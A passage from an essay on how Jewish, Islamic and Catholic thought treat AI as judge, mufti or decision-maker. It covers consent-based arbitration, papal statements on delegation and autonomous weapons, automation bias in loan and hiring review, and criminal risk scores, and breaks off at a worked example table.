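Requirements of character are harder to classify. If jurists wanted honest and even-tempered judges only to protect litigants, a well-tested machine might do as well as a human or better, since it has no inclination to take bribes and doesn't lose its temper. But Maimonides describes judges who have overcome their own bad inclinations, and who have the courage to rescue the oppressed, as Moses did when shepherds drove women away from a well. A machine that was never inclined to take bribes has not overcome anything. Maimonides also tells a judge to imagine a sword at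 his neck and hell open before him. This might make the judge more careful, but it also reminds him that God will judge him.

A machine fails nearly every requirement of legal status, since it is not an adult, a Jew, a Muslim or a free man. Critics of AI should be wary of relying on these requirements, because they also kept out women and slaves. Rajabi and colleagues argue that if Islamic law rejects a child, a sinner or a woman as judge, it must reject AI all the more. This follows only if AI shares whatever defect led jurists to exclude the others. Al-Mawardi excluded women because he believed that God had given men more intelligence and discernment. That belief is false, and even if it were true, it would not count against an intelligent machine.

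His reason for excluding children is better. A child is not accountable, and a child's words do not legally bind even the child, so they can hardly bind other people. The same is true of a chatbot, which would lose nothing if its output said that it owed a debt.

Jewish law similarly ties a king's authority to judge to whether he can be judged himself. Maimonides lets kings descended from David act as judges, and lets people bring claims against them. Other Israelite kings can neither judge nor stand trial, because they do not humble themselves before the Torah and the result could be disastrous. The Talmud reasons that if nobody could judge the Davidic kings, they could not judge anyone else.

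The principle that only someone who can face judgment may judge others supports an objection based on standing, not on sex or birth. It seems to require that the judge himself be answerable. People can sue a machine's owner, whereas nobody could sue the king, but the owner would be answering for the machine.

Maimonides excludes even Davidic kings from the Sanhedrin, because the other judges may not disagree with a king. If judges felt unable to contradict software, seating it with them would cause much the same problem.

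### Judges whom both parties accept

The most difficult counterexample comes from Jewish law itself. In *Mishnayos Sanhedrin Perek 3 Mishnah 2*, which the Talmud discusses at Sanhedrin 24a, one litigant tells the other that he will accept as judge his own father, his opponent's father, or three cattle herders who know no law. None of them is qualified. Rabbi Meir lets the litigant change his mind, but the other rabbis hold him to the verdict.

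Maimonides follows the majority and specifies when consent becomes binding, in a chapter translated as *Choosing Judges, Waivers, and Finality of Judgment*. If the litigant confirms his consent with a *kinyan*, a formal act that seals an agreement, he can't withdraw. Without one, he can withdraw until the court gives its verdict. Consent can therefore make up for a judge's lack of learning, but Maimonides says in the same chapter that a litigant can't force his opponent to appear before a judge whom only the litigant has chosen, even if that judge is a great sage.

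Two business partners who disagree about how to divide 20,000 euros might agree to let a chatbot decide. If they could have chosen three cattle herders as judges, it is not obvious why they can't choose a chatbot that draws on far more law than the herders know.

Who may sit as judge depends partly on what the parties' consent does. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Validating Disqualified Witnesses and Judges (I)* contrasts two medieval explanations. Rashbam, a French commentator, compares accepting an unfit judge to admitting a debt in court, which can create a new obligation. On this view, the parties have agreed to pay whatever a particular person decides, without setting up a court. Ravya, a German authority, worries that the parties are changing rules laid down in the Torah, which private agreements normally can't do. His worry makes sense only if their consent turns the unfit person into a real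 judge.

Rashbam's explanation easily allows the partners to use the chatbot. If each has promised to pay according to its answer, its qualifications hardly matter, and they could presumably have agreed to toss a coin instead. Ravya's explanation is less favourable. Yeshivat Har Etzion suggests that on his view litigants may be able to change which people are fit to judge but not how a court operates, such as whether it can sit at night. Changing which people are fit to judge would not help a chatbot, because it isn't a person.

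The rabbis of the Talmud held that consent works even for someone who is unfit to judge any case, which helps the partners. They distinguished such a person from a litigant's father, who is unfit only because he is related to one of the parties and is otherwise "fit to judge for the general public", in Sefaria's translation.

The best argument against them is that Jewish law limits consent in other ways. The *Shulchan Arukh* forbids Jews to take their disputes to non-Jewish courts even if both sides agree, and even if the court would apply the same rule as a rabbinic one. The traditional concern is that doing so honours another legal system above the Torah. Some later authorities are more lenient about an individual non-Jew whom both parties trust. A chatbot that applied ordinary commercial law would resemble the forbidden court, but if the partners told it to use Jewish law or find a fair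 compromise, it would be more like the cattle herders.

Even if Jewish law lets litigants accept an algorithm as their judge, their consent may count only in monetary cases. The fifteenth-century authority known as Tashbetz set that limit, although some other medieval comments imply that consent could extend further. If he was right, a couple could not give a chatbot the power to rule on the validity of their divorce.

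Islamic law has a form of private arbitration, *tahkim*. According to Al Ramahi (2008), it is distinctive because the parties choose the arbitrator themselves and voluntarily accept the decision. But many jurists require an arbitrator to have a qadi's qualifications. The Hanbali school is more lenient because it treats arbitration as similar to agency. Even under this view, a machine could not arbitrate, because it doesn't qualify as an agent either.

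Al-Mawardi thought that non-Muslims could not hold judicial office, but rulers commonly appointed them to settle disputes within their own communities. He explained that such an appointee's decisions bound members of the community "because they voluntarily submit to him", and that anyone who refused could go to a Muslim court instead. Two Muslim traders might similarly treat a chatbot's decision as something they had chosen to honour. It would be safer for them to ask the chatbot to propose a settlement and then both accept its terms, because they would be consenting to the result and would not need an arbitrator.

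Rajabi and colleagues reject AI as an arbitrator as well as a judge. They cite Qur'an 4:35, which calls for one arbitrator from each family to reconcile a quarrelling couple, and Shia traditions that tell disputants to look for a man who knows the law. They also suggest that people might not feel a quarrel is over even after receiving what a machine awards them. That may be true of a marriage, but two traders could well prefer a machine because it has no personal ties to either of them.

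The partners can therefore probably bind themselves to a chatbot's answer about money, at least in Jewish law, but the answer binds them because they agreed to it. This does little to justify automated decisions by a state. Josélia de Brito did not choose the app as a litigant chooses his father or a cattle herder as judge, because the institute that owed her a pension had already decided how it would handle her claim.

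### Verdicts, psak and fatwas

A court's verdict binds the losing party whether or not he accepts it, but a Muslim who receives a *fatwa*, the opinion of a scholar called a mufti, is not bound by it and can ask another mufti. Al-Mawardi allowed a slave to give fatwas because doing so involved no exercise of authority, though he required as much learning of a mufti as of a qadi, or judge. On his reasoning, a machine's legal status is a bigger obstacle to judging cases than to answering questions.

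*Psak*, a rabbi's ruling on a question of Jewish law, is more than advice, although no official enforces it. If a rabbi tells someone that a chicken is not kosher, the Talmud bars another rabbi from permitting it.

In Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?*, the American Orthodox rabbi Gil Student considers whether Jews could accept rulings from an AI that had mastered all of rabbinic literature. He first discusses the argument that a *posek* (someone who issues such rulings) needs God's help, which a machine would not receive. He is not persuaded, because God might give that help for the questioner's sake, and could then give it through a machine.

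Student's own argument depends on the difference between looking up a ruling and making one. The Talmud forbids a pupil to rule in front of his teacher, but the thirteenth-century German authority Meir of Rothenburg allowed him to repeat a ruling found in a book. Student thinks an AI may do this too, and might do it better than a person. Making a new ruling is different because it is a religious act. Leviticus 10:11 commands the priests to teach Israel the law, and a medieval French rabbi counted ruling as a commandment for anyone capable of it. Student infers that only someone who belongs to the covenant and performs its commandments can make a ruling, which excludes non-Jews and machines.

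Student presents this as a suggestion and admits that he knows of no text that bars a learned non-Jew. His test also differs from al-Mawardi's reason for excluding children. Student would accept a ruling from a qualified Jewish child, because belonging to the covenant matters more to him than being fully accountable.

In practice, it may be hard to separate looking up a rule from issuing a ruling. If a drop of milk falls into a pot of beef stew, the codes generally permit the stew as long as there is at least sixty times as much stew as milk. An AI that finds this rule, asks how big the pot is and tells the cook to go ahead has done slightly more than quote the rule. Student leaves personal considerations and mitigating circumstances to the rabbi, but many everyday questions don't seem to involve any.

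### Cherlow on asking a rabbi

Yuval Cherlow, an Israeli Orthodox rabbi, is more doubtful about the usual arguments against AI rulings. In *Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings*, written for the ethics centre of the Israeli rabbinic organisation Tzohar, he says the whole rabbinic world currently holds that only a qualified rabbi can rule. He sees two difficulties with relying on this view. First, the practice of observant Jews also shapes Jewish law, so a rule against AI would have little effect if they ignored it. Second, AI learns from the rulings of qualified rabbis, and some respected rabbinic works only compile earlier rulings.

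He is also not convinced by the objection that machines lack emotion. An AI could learn from millions of past responsa how feeling affects a ruling, without feeling anything itself, and some rabbis rule quite formally, leaving emotion out almost entirely. It is hard to test whether a machine rules correctly, because rabbis often disagree about the correct answer.

Cherlow's own argument starts from Exodus 18, where Moses explains to his father-in-law that the people come to him "to seek God". Cherlow takes this to mean that someone who consults a rabbi wants more than a practical solution. The person also makes contact with another human being, who belongs to a line of authorities going back generations. He believes that even if a reader could not tell a rabbi's written responsum from a machine's, it would still matter to know that a person had written it.

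Unlike the argument from emotion, this one would still hold if a machine could imitate a rabbi perfectly. But it only gives people a reason to want to ask a rabbi, and doesn't show that a machine's answer would be invalid. It is also more convincing for some questions than others. A couple asking about fertility treatment may badly want to talk to someone who has known other couples in their position, while the cook with the stew may only want to know whether to serve it. Cherlow sometimes hopes and sometimes predicts that God-fearing Jews will not turn to AI for rulings, but he is happy for rabbis to use it to find sources and challenge their own views.

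### AI as a mufti

At a fatwa workshop in Singapore in June 2025, Koutoub Moustapha Sano, the secretary general of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, said that only qualified scholars may issue fatwas. The Academy's *Secretary General Emphasizes Importance of Harnessing AI in Contemporary Fatwa Issuance* (2025) reports that he welcomed AI as a way to speed up research and connect questioners with muftis, but said that it is not qualified for *ijtihad*, the independent reasoning by which jurists derive law, and can't properly weigh conflicting evidence. A speech by one official carries less weight than a resolution, and the Academy's resolution on AI from the month before has no rule about muftis.

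Sano compared unqualified people who give fatwas to people who practise medicine without a licence. The comparison suggests an objection based on competence, since the main purpose of medical licences is to protect patients from incompetent treatment. A critic would need some further reason to refuse a licence to a machine that gave reliably sound answers. Sano also warned individual scholars against giving fatwas on complex public questions, such as economics and medicine, and wanted specialised councils to handle them, so he evidently thinks that being human and learned does not always qualify someone to give a fatwa.

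### Machines in religious courts

Muslim scholars who reject AI as a judge still tend to welcome it as an assistant. Rajabi and colleagues describe three positions among contemporary Shia jurists on using AI as a judge: it needs the religious authority's approval, it is permissible without restriction, or it is permissible only on conditions such as accurate data and usefulness to a human judge. Rajabi and colleagues themselves conclude that AI may serve only as the judge's tool. They mention a prediction that within fifty years machines will detect dishonest litigants with more than 99% accuracy, but say that even this would not make a machine's judgment legitimate, so here, at least, they are objecting to the machine's standing to judge.

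*AI Robot Judges and Judicial Decision-Making* (Masoudian, Kazemi and Arabshirazi, 2025), another Iranian study, gives more attention to the case for robot judges. Judging is a collective duty in Islamic law, so once enough people perform it, everyone else is excused. A defender of robot judges can argue from this that God wants disputes settled properly and cares less about who settles them.

Only some collective duties require a human to perform them. If a dog pulls out a drowning man, nobody has failed in the duty to save him, but playing a recording of the funeral prayer would not count as performing it. Someone defending robot judges must show that judging is more like the rescue. Masoudian and colleagues think it is closer to an office that God has assigned to human beings, and they cite the trust that the heavens and the earth refused. Yet they concede that today's judges mostly match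 the facts of a case to existing laws, under supervision, and that a robot might conceivably do the same. Their objection then rests partly on the claim that robots can't cope with the complexities of a trial, which better robots could disprove. They propose that judges may use robots at any stage and admit their data as evidence, but that the presiding judge alone must give the final judgment.

Tuan Ibrahim reaches a similar conclusion for Malaysia's Syariah courts. AI has no *ahliyyah*, or legal capacity, but the principle that things are permissible by default lets judges use it to analyse evidence and organise cases.

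Published accounts of religious courts using AI are scarce. Tuan Ibrahim wrote in March 2025 that AI was still hard to find in Malaysia's Syariah judiciary, although the courts had introduced electronic filing and evidence management systems. State courts in some Muslim countries have gone further. Masoudian and colleagues report that since July 2023 a Dubai platform for rental disputes has used AI to draft preliminary judgments, which a human judge must review and approve.

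Pakistan's Supreme Court discussed the use of AI in judging in April 2025, in *Ishfaq Ahmed v Mushtaq Ahmed*. A man in Lahore wanted to evict his brother for not paying rent, and the case had lasted more than seven years. The delay led Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah to consider how AI might help the courts. According to the High Court of Sindh's *Fortnightly Bench Update* (2025), he welcomed its use for legal research, drafting and assigning cases, and mentioned Judge-GPT, a tool that Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy had introduced for judges. He also warned about invented citations and excessive reliance on software, and said that AI must never replace a judge's own decision. He asked the bodies responsible for judicial policy to write guidelines.

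The Supreme Court is not a religious court, and Shah based his limits on the constitutional right to a fair trial, but he also spoke of conscience and compassion. Dawn quoted him describing the moral and emotional core of justice as "qualities that AI can never replicate (at least today)". The words in brackets make it unclear whether he objected to machines as such or only to their abilities in 2025. He added that people regard justice as legitimate because they believe a fellow human being has listened to them and acted with conscience. Like Cherlow's argument, this would still apply to a machine that imitated a judge perfectly, as long as people knew it was a machine.

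## Advising a decision and making it

The Iranian and Malaysian scholars who bar AI from judging still let a judge consult it, provided that the judge makes the decision. Justice Shah in Pakistan allows consultation on the same condition. Their position depends on what counts as making the decision, because an institution can give software a large share in a decision without formally delegating that decision.

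### Six ways to handle a loan application

Suppose Marta, a florist, asks her bank for 12,000 euros to replace her van. Last spring she missed two payments on an earlier loan while she was in hospital. The bank could use software in any of six ways, and each leaves less to the loan officer than the one before:

1. **Information.** The software collects Marta's accounts and credit history, and an officer reads them and decides.
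2. **Ranking.** The software sorts the week's applications by the predicted risk of default, and the officer works through them in that order.
3. **Recommendation.** The software recommends refusing Marta, and the officer decides whether to do so.
4. **Default unless overruled.** The software schedules a refusal for five o'clock on Friday, and it goes out unless an officer stops it.
5. **Action with later review.** The refusal goes out at once, and an officer looks at it afterwards if Marta complains.
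6. **Action without review.** The refusal goes out and nobody at the bank ever looks at it.

An algorithm that provides information, ranks options or recommends one is normally supporting a person's decision. If it acts, the decision has been delegated to it, whether or not someone reviews the action later. A default, which takes effect unless someone intervenes, can be either. In Marta's case, the refusal takes effect on Friday unless the bank's officer changes it. If the officer reads her file before then and agrees with the refusal, a person has judged her case, but if the officer is on holiday, nobody has, even though the bank's written procedure is the same.

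Ranking can also turn into delegation. If the bank has money for forty loans and the officer stops reading at the fortieth application, nobody has judged Marta's, which is 150th on the list. Even a summary can change the officer's judgment if it lists the missed payments but omits the hospital stay.

Researchers tend to use broader categories. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, distinguishes between people *in* the loop, who influence every decision, people *on* the loop, who monitor the system and step in when necessary, and people *out of* the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds people *over* the loop, who set objectives and review overall performance. A bank manager who checks default rates every quarter is over the loop. She may never hear of Marta, so, like the Baptist head of the pension agency, she can answer for the tool but not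 for the judgment about Marta.

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) treats loan approval as a high-risk use of AI and gives the final decision to a loan officer or risk manager, who can override the system in exceptional circumstances such as temporary financial hardship. This is the third arrangement on the list, and it is meant for circumstances like Marta's time in hospital.

A bank might also let the software approve loans by itself and send every proposed refusal to an officer. The approvals would still be delegated, since nobody would have judged those cases. But it is hard to find a strong objection to them in the Catholic texts, because Leo XIV's main worry about such systems is that they exclude people. He seems to object more to software having the power to turn someone away than to its making the judgment.

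### The Catholic wordings compared

The Vatican writes in *Antiqua et Nova* that "AI should assist, not replace, human judgment". The sentence comes from a paragraph on the dignity of work, next to a warning against reducing workers to cogs in a machine, so it protects the loan officer's job at least as much as Marta's application. Read out of context, it seems to rule out everything beyond a recommendation, though "should" makes it sound more like an aim than a prohibition.

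The note's statement that users answer for the power they "have delegated" makes them responsible for delegating but does not forbid it. The Vatican also wants accountability at each stage of a decision. A bank could arguably provide this by naming an executive to answer for its automatic refusals.

The passage closest to Marta's case quotes Pope Francis, who said that in social and economic matters "we should be cautious about delegating judgments to algorithms" that process data on people's makeup and past behaviour. Someone can be cautious and still delegate, given good reasons and safeguards. But Francis also said that past behaviour should not deny a person the opportunity to change, and that we "cannot allow" algorithms to exclude compassion. He was therefore much stricter about some of the results than about the method. A bank that tested its software carefully and then let it refuse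 everyone with two missed payments might be cautious enough and still do what he condemned.

The Vatican makes no such allowance for medicine, where it says decisions about treatment must always remain with a person and "should never be delegated to AI". Its reason is that health professionals are responsible for their patients, and a banker's responsibility for an applicant is not obviously of the same kind.

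In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo warns that decisions about credit, employment and access to public services "risk being fully delegated" to automated systems. The word "fully" suggests that partial delegation troubles him less. He also writes that a system which excludes people "without the possibility of appeal" contradicts human dignity, and he wants it to be clear who must justify a decision and remedy any harm. An automatic refusal would meet much of this standard if Marta could then get a genuine review, but not if she had no appeal, however accurate the refusal was.

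### The speech of 30 October 2026

Leo returned to the subject in an address to AI scientists, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). The Pontifical Academy for Life had organised their meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark took part, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

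The third of Leo's five points begins, "certain decisions must never be delegated". Two sentences later, as quoted in English in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026), he asks for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" wherever someone's life or freedom is at stake or force may be used. These demands differ because a person can oversee a decision without making it. An officer who could have stopped Friday's refusal has oversight of it, and so, in a looser sense, does an auditor who samples a hundred refusals a month, but neither need have judged Marta's case. If oversight of this kind were enough, police could let a system order arrests as long as an officer could release people afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with never delegating the decision.

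Francis had similarly combined two demands in his speech to the G7 in June 2024. He said that decision-making "must always be left to the human person", but also that human dignity depends on proper human control over the choices AI programs make (USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024)). These demands are hard to reconcile, because a choice made by a program has not been left to a person.

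Translation may explain some of the difficulty. The Italian version of Leo's speech has *controllo umano*, and *controllo* can mean either checking something or being in command of it. Leo also cites three paragraphs of *Magnifica Humanitas*, whose English text says that the decision to use lethal force may not be delegated to "opaque or automated processes" and must remain under human "control". A pope is unlikely to relax an encyclical in a speech five months later, so Leo was probably summarising that requirement, and "oversight" makes it sound weaker than he intended.

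But those paragraphs are about war, and the speech also covers decisions about freedom. Leo's examples are a person in a border-control database and a person on a "target list" in the English version. In the Italian, it is a list of suspects, which suggests police work more than air strikes. In August he had told the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, whose field is public administration, that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines" (Hale (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV to the World’s Governments*). Perhaps he chose a looser word than "decision" because he had so many kinds of case in mind.

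*Magnifica Humanitas* also offers a way to tell these cases apart, because it forbids people to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. If an officer reviews Marta's refusal and finds a mistake, Marta can still get her van a few weeks late. A review of a missile strike can establish who was to blame, but it can't undo the strike. Later review is therefore a much better safeguard for loans than for weapons. Detention falls between them, since the police can release a prisoner but can't undo the night already spent in a cell.

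### Lethal autonomous weapons

The clearest Catholic prohibition applies to weapons that identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. Pope Francis told leaders at a G7 summit that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". According to ANSA's *Pope says no machine can take human life* (2024), he wanted governments to ban the use of these weapons, starting by introducing more meaningful human control.

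In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo considers the idea of "artificial moral agents", machines that could supposedly tell right from wrong more consistently than people can. He replies that moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person, and concludes that it is "not permissible" to entrust lethal decisions to such machines. His objection is that a machine lacks the standing to make these decisions, not that it would make them inconsistently, so a more accurate weapon would not answer it.

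Two of his other arguments are good reasons to worry about automated war, but they don't depend on whether a machine or a person chooses the target. One is that autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war, which undermines the principle that force should be a last resort. This might also be true of remotely piloted drones, even though a person fires every missile. The other is that technology which lets people attack without seeing a human face lowers the moral threshold of conflict, which was already true of long-range artillery.

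Leo wants developers to give AI systems sound values and appropriate limits, as far as possible. He would presumably welcome software that blocked an order to fire on a hospital, as long as it could not open fire by itself.

The prohibition is harder to apply to software that proposes a house as a target and gives an officer twenty seconds to approve it. Formally, the software only makes a recommendation, and the officer decides. Leo's criteria suggest that this is not enough, because he requires a chain of responsibility that others can identify and verify, and he says that speed should never be the supreme motive for irreversible decisions in war. But he sets no minimum time, and an army could argue that twenty seconds is plenty for a tank in an open field. The World Council of Churches avoids this problem because it supports a halt to AI targeting that also covers decision support.

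Governments have not agreed to a ban. The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. In August, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had urged them to start negotiating a legally binding instrument. They called machines autonomously targeting humans a "moral red line". In his October speech, Leo had also asked the states for concrete steps towards a ban.

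On 21 November the countries at the conference agreed to work towards an international agreement on autonomous weapons. Most wanted it to be binding, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to opposition from those two countries. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

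### Automation bias

A person who has the final say may still accept whatever the machine suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias leads to what *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. A loan officer makes an error of commission if she refuses Marta a loan because the software recommends it, despite a letter from the hospital in the file. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks another applicant's forged payslip because the software didn't flag it.

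*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes several older studies. Flight crews followed an automated recommendation they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Judges in Kentucky, however, adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their earlier practice.

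A more recent experiment included decisions like Marta's. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some worked with a system designed to be fair and others with a generic one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, and were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias but no less nationality bias.

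The overseers agreed with the AI's advice only 55% of the time, so the study is weak evidence that people rubber-stamp what a computer tells them, although it is sometimes cited for that. If each decision had only two possible answers, tossing a coin would have produced nearly as much agreement. In an early account, the Commission's own EU Policy Lab (2024) even wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Their main failing was that they didn't reject bad advice any more often than good advice.

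This result is awkward for religious critics who also defend human review as a protection against bias. Most of these professionals seem to have used their own judgment, as the critics want, and the outcomes were still discriminatory. The result doesn't refute the objection from standing, which is only that a person must decide, whether or not they decide fairly, but that objection offers little reassurance to an applicant with a foreign name.

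In other experiments, people deferred to algorithms much more. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, 528 people screened CVs with help from a racially biased AI and reproduced its bias almost perfectly, according to *The Overreliance Trap*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI. Other researchers, writing in The Parliament Magazine, found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They also mention successes, such as child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's erroneous advice.

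Automation bias is difficult to express as a single figure because its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cites research in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from an AI, so distrust of machines is also common.

Frequent agreement also does not prove that a reviewer has stopped thinking. If the software is right about 95 applications in 100, a careful officer should agree with it about 95 times. A bank that wants to know whether she is judging the cases would have to include some it knows the software got wrong and see whether she notices.

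### What a reviewer needs

In Aquinas's terms, an officer who signs a refusal without considering it has commanded but not judged, even if she has formal authority over the decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the system changes what she pays attention to and how confident she feels.

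The officer first needs enough time. If she has to handle 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. That is enough to check whether Marta's income meets a fixed minimum, but probably not to ring her and ask about last spring.

The loan officer also needs information that she can check. If the screen shows only a risk score of 412, she can only accept it or guess. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. "Two missed payments in April and May" is easy to check, and it gives the officer something specific to ask Marta about. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) draws on research that describes useful explanations as contrastive, which means they show why one result occurred instead of another. Marta's explanation would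 show what had to be different for the bank to approve her loan.

Authority to overrule the software has to exist in practice as well as on paper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that where an employer measures staff by how much they get through, overriding the software should not hurt their careers. A bank officer who can agree with one click but has to write a page whenever she disagrees will soon learn that the bank prefers her to agree.

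Willingness to disagree is the hardest of these for an employer to supply. One method is to make the officer record her own decision before she sees the software's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* reports that this reduces over-reliance, although people prefer designs that don't require it. It also helps answer the religious objection, because the first judgment is plainly the officer's own. If the software then points out a debt she had missed and she changes her mind, she has taken good counsel. The drawback for the bank is that she still does nearly all the work the software was bought to save.

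Most banks will probably show the officer the recommendation first. The decision can still be her own if she has checked her reasons and could give them to Marta, and if she would have approved the loan if Marta had answered differently. By this standard, she can agree with the software every day for a month and still be making the decisions. Rejecting every tenth recommendation to look independent would not count as deciding.

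These conditions may become harder to meet as the software improves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a system weakens the abilities that oversight requires, and that people are least prepared for the cases where they are needed most, those that are rare or call for deep familiarity. After five years of agreeing with sound recommendations, an officer may no longer know how to read a florist's accounts. To maintain that skill, the bank would have to let her decide some applications without a recommendation, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand.

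## Repentance, mercy and criminal risk scores

Criminal courts use software much as Marta's bank does. A program estimates how likely someone is to offend again, and a judge, parole board or probation officer takes the estimate into account. Religious critics further object that these scores tie people to their past, whereas Judaism, Christianity and Islam all teach that a person can turn away from it.

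### Repentance and mercy

The Hebrew word for repentance, *teshuvah*, and the Arabic word, *tawba*, both come from verbs that mean "to return". In his Laws of Repentance, Maimonides requires the sinner to give up the sin, regret it, resolve never to repeat it and confess it to God aloud. The thirteenth-century Syrian jurist al-Nawawi lists nearly the same conditions for tawba, except for confession. Both add that someone who has wronged another person must also put that right, so a burglar who regrets the theft but keeps the jewellery has not repented. Christians often speak of conversion, a change of mind and of life. In Catholic practice, it involves sorrow for the sin, confession to a priest and some act of amends.

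Maimonides also writes that repentance is complete when a person finds himself in the same situation, able to commit the same sin, and holds back because he has repented, not because he is afraid or too weak. By this standard, prison offers little evidence of repentance, since an imprisoned burglar has no opportunity to burgle houses. Other rabbinic sources accept evidence that is easier to get. The Talmud (Sanhedrin 25b) bars habitual dice players from testifying, but readmits them once they have smashed their dice and given up playing even without stakes.

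Aquinas defines *mercy* as compassion for someone's distress that moves us to help if we can. In a court, it means that a person entitled to impose a burden lightens it for the sake of the person who would bear it. *Leniency* is a lighter outcome, whatever its cause, and *accuracy* is getting the facts or the forecast right.

Suppose Luca, who is serving his third sentence for burglary, asks a judge to let him spend the last year at home. If she agrees because he is unlikely to reoffend, her decision may be accurate, but it isn't merciful. If a new rule sends every burglar home a year early, Luca benefits from leniency rather than mercy. The judge shows mercy if she thinks he deserves to spend his whole sentence in prison but sends him home because his mother is dying.

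The religious objection to risk scores therefore has two parts. The first is an objection from performance. If Luca has changed and his score doesn't reflect it, the score is inaccurate, and better data might correct it. The second is an objection from standing, the complaint that a machine cannot show mercy. However accurate its forecasts, a program has no compassion to act on and no claim of its own to give up.

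### How a risk score uses the past

To build a risk score, researchers take the records of several thousand offenders, note who was arrested or convicted again within, say, two years, and work out which recorded characteristics correlate with that outcome. They give each characteristic a weight. An official then enters the same facts about a new person, and the program combines the weights into a probability or a category such as "high risk". The program predicts whether the person will be caught again, which isn't the same as whether they will commit another crime.

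People can change some of the facts used in risk scores but not others. Among the tools for assessing men who have committed sexual offences, STATIC-99R relies mostly on fixed facts, such as earlier convictions and whether a victim was a stranger. STABLE-2007 covers things that change slowly, such as impulsiveness, and ACUTE-2007 covers things that can change within days, such as drunkenness or access to potential victims.

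OxRec, a general tool that the Dutch probation service adopted in 2018, mixes the two kinds. Luca can't undo his first conviction. He can perhaps stop using drugs and earn more, but he has little control over the score OxRec gives his neighbourhood. He will also get older, which lowers most risk scores whether or not he repents.

A change also has to be recorded before it can affect the score. If Luca returns the jewellery to the woman he stole it from, he has done something that both Maimonides and al-Nawawi require, but the form may well have no box for it.

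### Francis's argument

The usual Catholic text on this subject is paragraph 94 of *Antiqua et Nova*, which consists mostly of two quotations from Pope Francis. In the shorter one, from his World Day of Peace message *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), he rejects identifying a unique person with "a set of data". The longer one, on caution about delegating judgments and the hope that people can change, is from his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023), given to an annual meeting of technologists and Church representatives.

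In that address, Francis was talking about inequality and the belief that the poor have only themselves to blame. The Vatican then applied his words to "social scoring", under the heading of privacy and surveillance. Neither passage mentions courts, so a critic who cites paragraph 94 against sentencing software is extending it. The extension is reasonable, because in the peace message Francis lists a convicted person's likelihood of reoffending among the things that AI might come to determine, alongside mortgages and asylum claims, and insists that algorithms must not take away the possibility of "leaving his or her past behind".

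*An exciting and fearsome tool*, the text Francis (2024) prepared for the June 2024 G7 summit, describes programs that help judges decide whether to let prisoners serve their sentences at home. These programs predict reoffending from the type of offence, behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment, and may also use ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Francis warns that this can build prejudice into the result, and that an old unpaid parking fine might count against someone. He adds that human beings "are always developing" and can surprise us, which a machine cannot take into account. According to PBS, the summit's leaders acknowledged in their final statement that algorithms predicting reoffending could affect the justice system.

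His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can change, sometimes in ways that nothing in their past would lead anyone to expect.
2. A just decision about someone's freedom leaves room for this.
3. A risk score treats a person as an instance of a group, which past records define.
4. Therefore a risk score should not have the last word on anyone's freedom.

The description of risk scores is correct, but it doesn't follow that the scores rule out the possibility of change. A score of 40% means that most people with similar records were not caught again. Some of them had presumably repented, though the score can't show which ones.

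Francis's claim that machines cannot take development into account is also too strong, since ACUTE-2007 is meant to track recent changes. The claim is more plausible for changes that don't yet appear in a record. A judge might miss such a change too, but she can ask Luca about it.

These texts do not forbid judges from reading risk scores, but Francis worries that a judge who uses a risk-scoring program "sometimes risks de facto delegating to a machine the last word".

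### A worked example

Suppose 200 of 1,000 prisoners will reoffend after release, and a tool correctly classifies 70% of those who will and 70% of those who won't.

| | Will reoffend | Will not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 140 | 240 | 380 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

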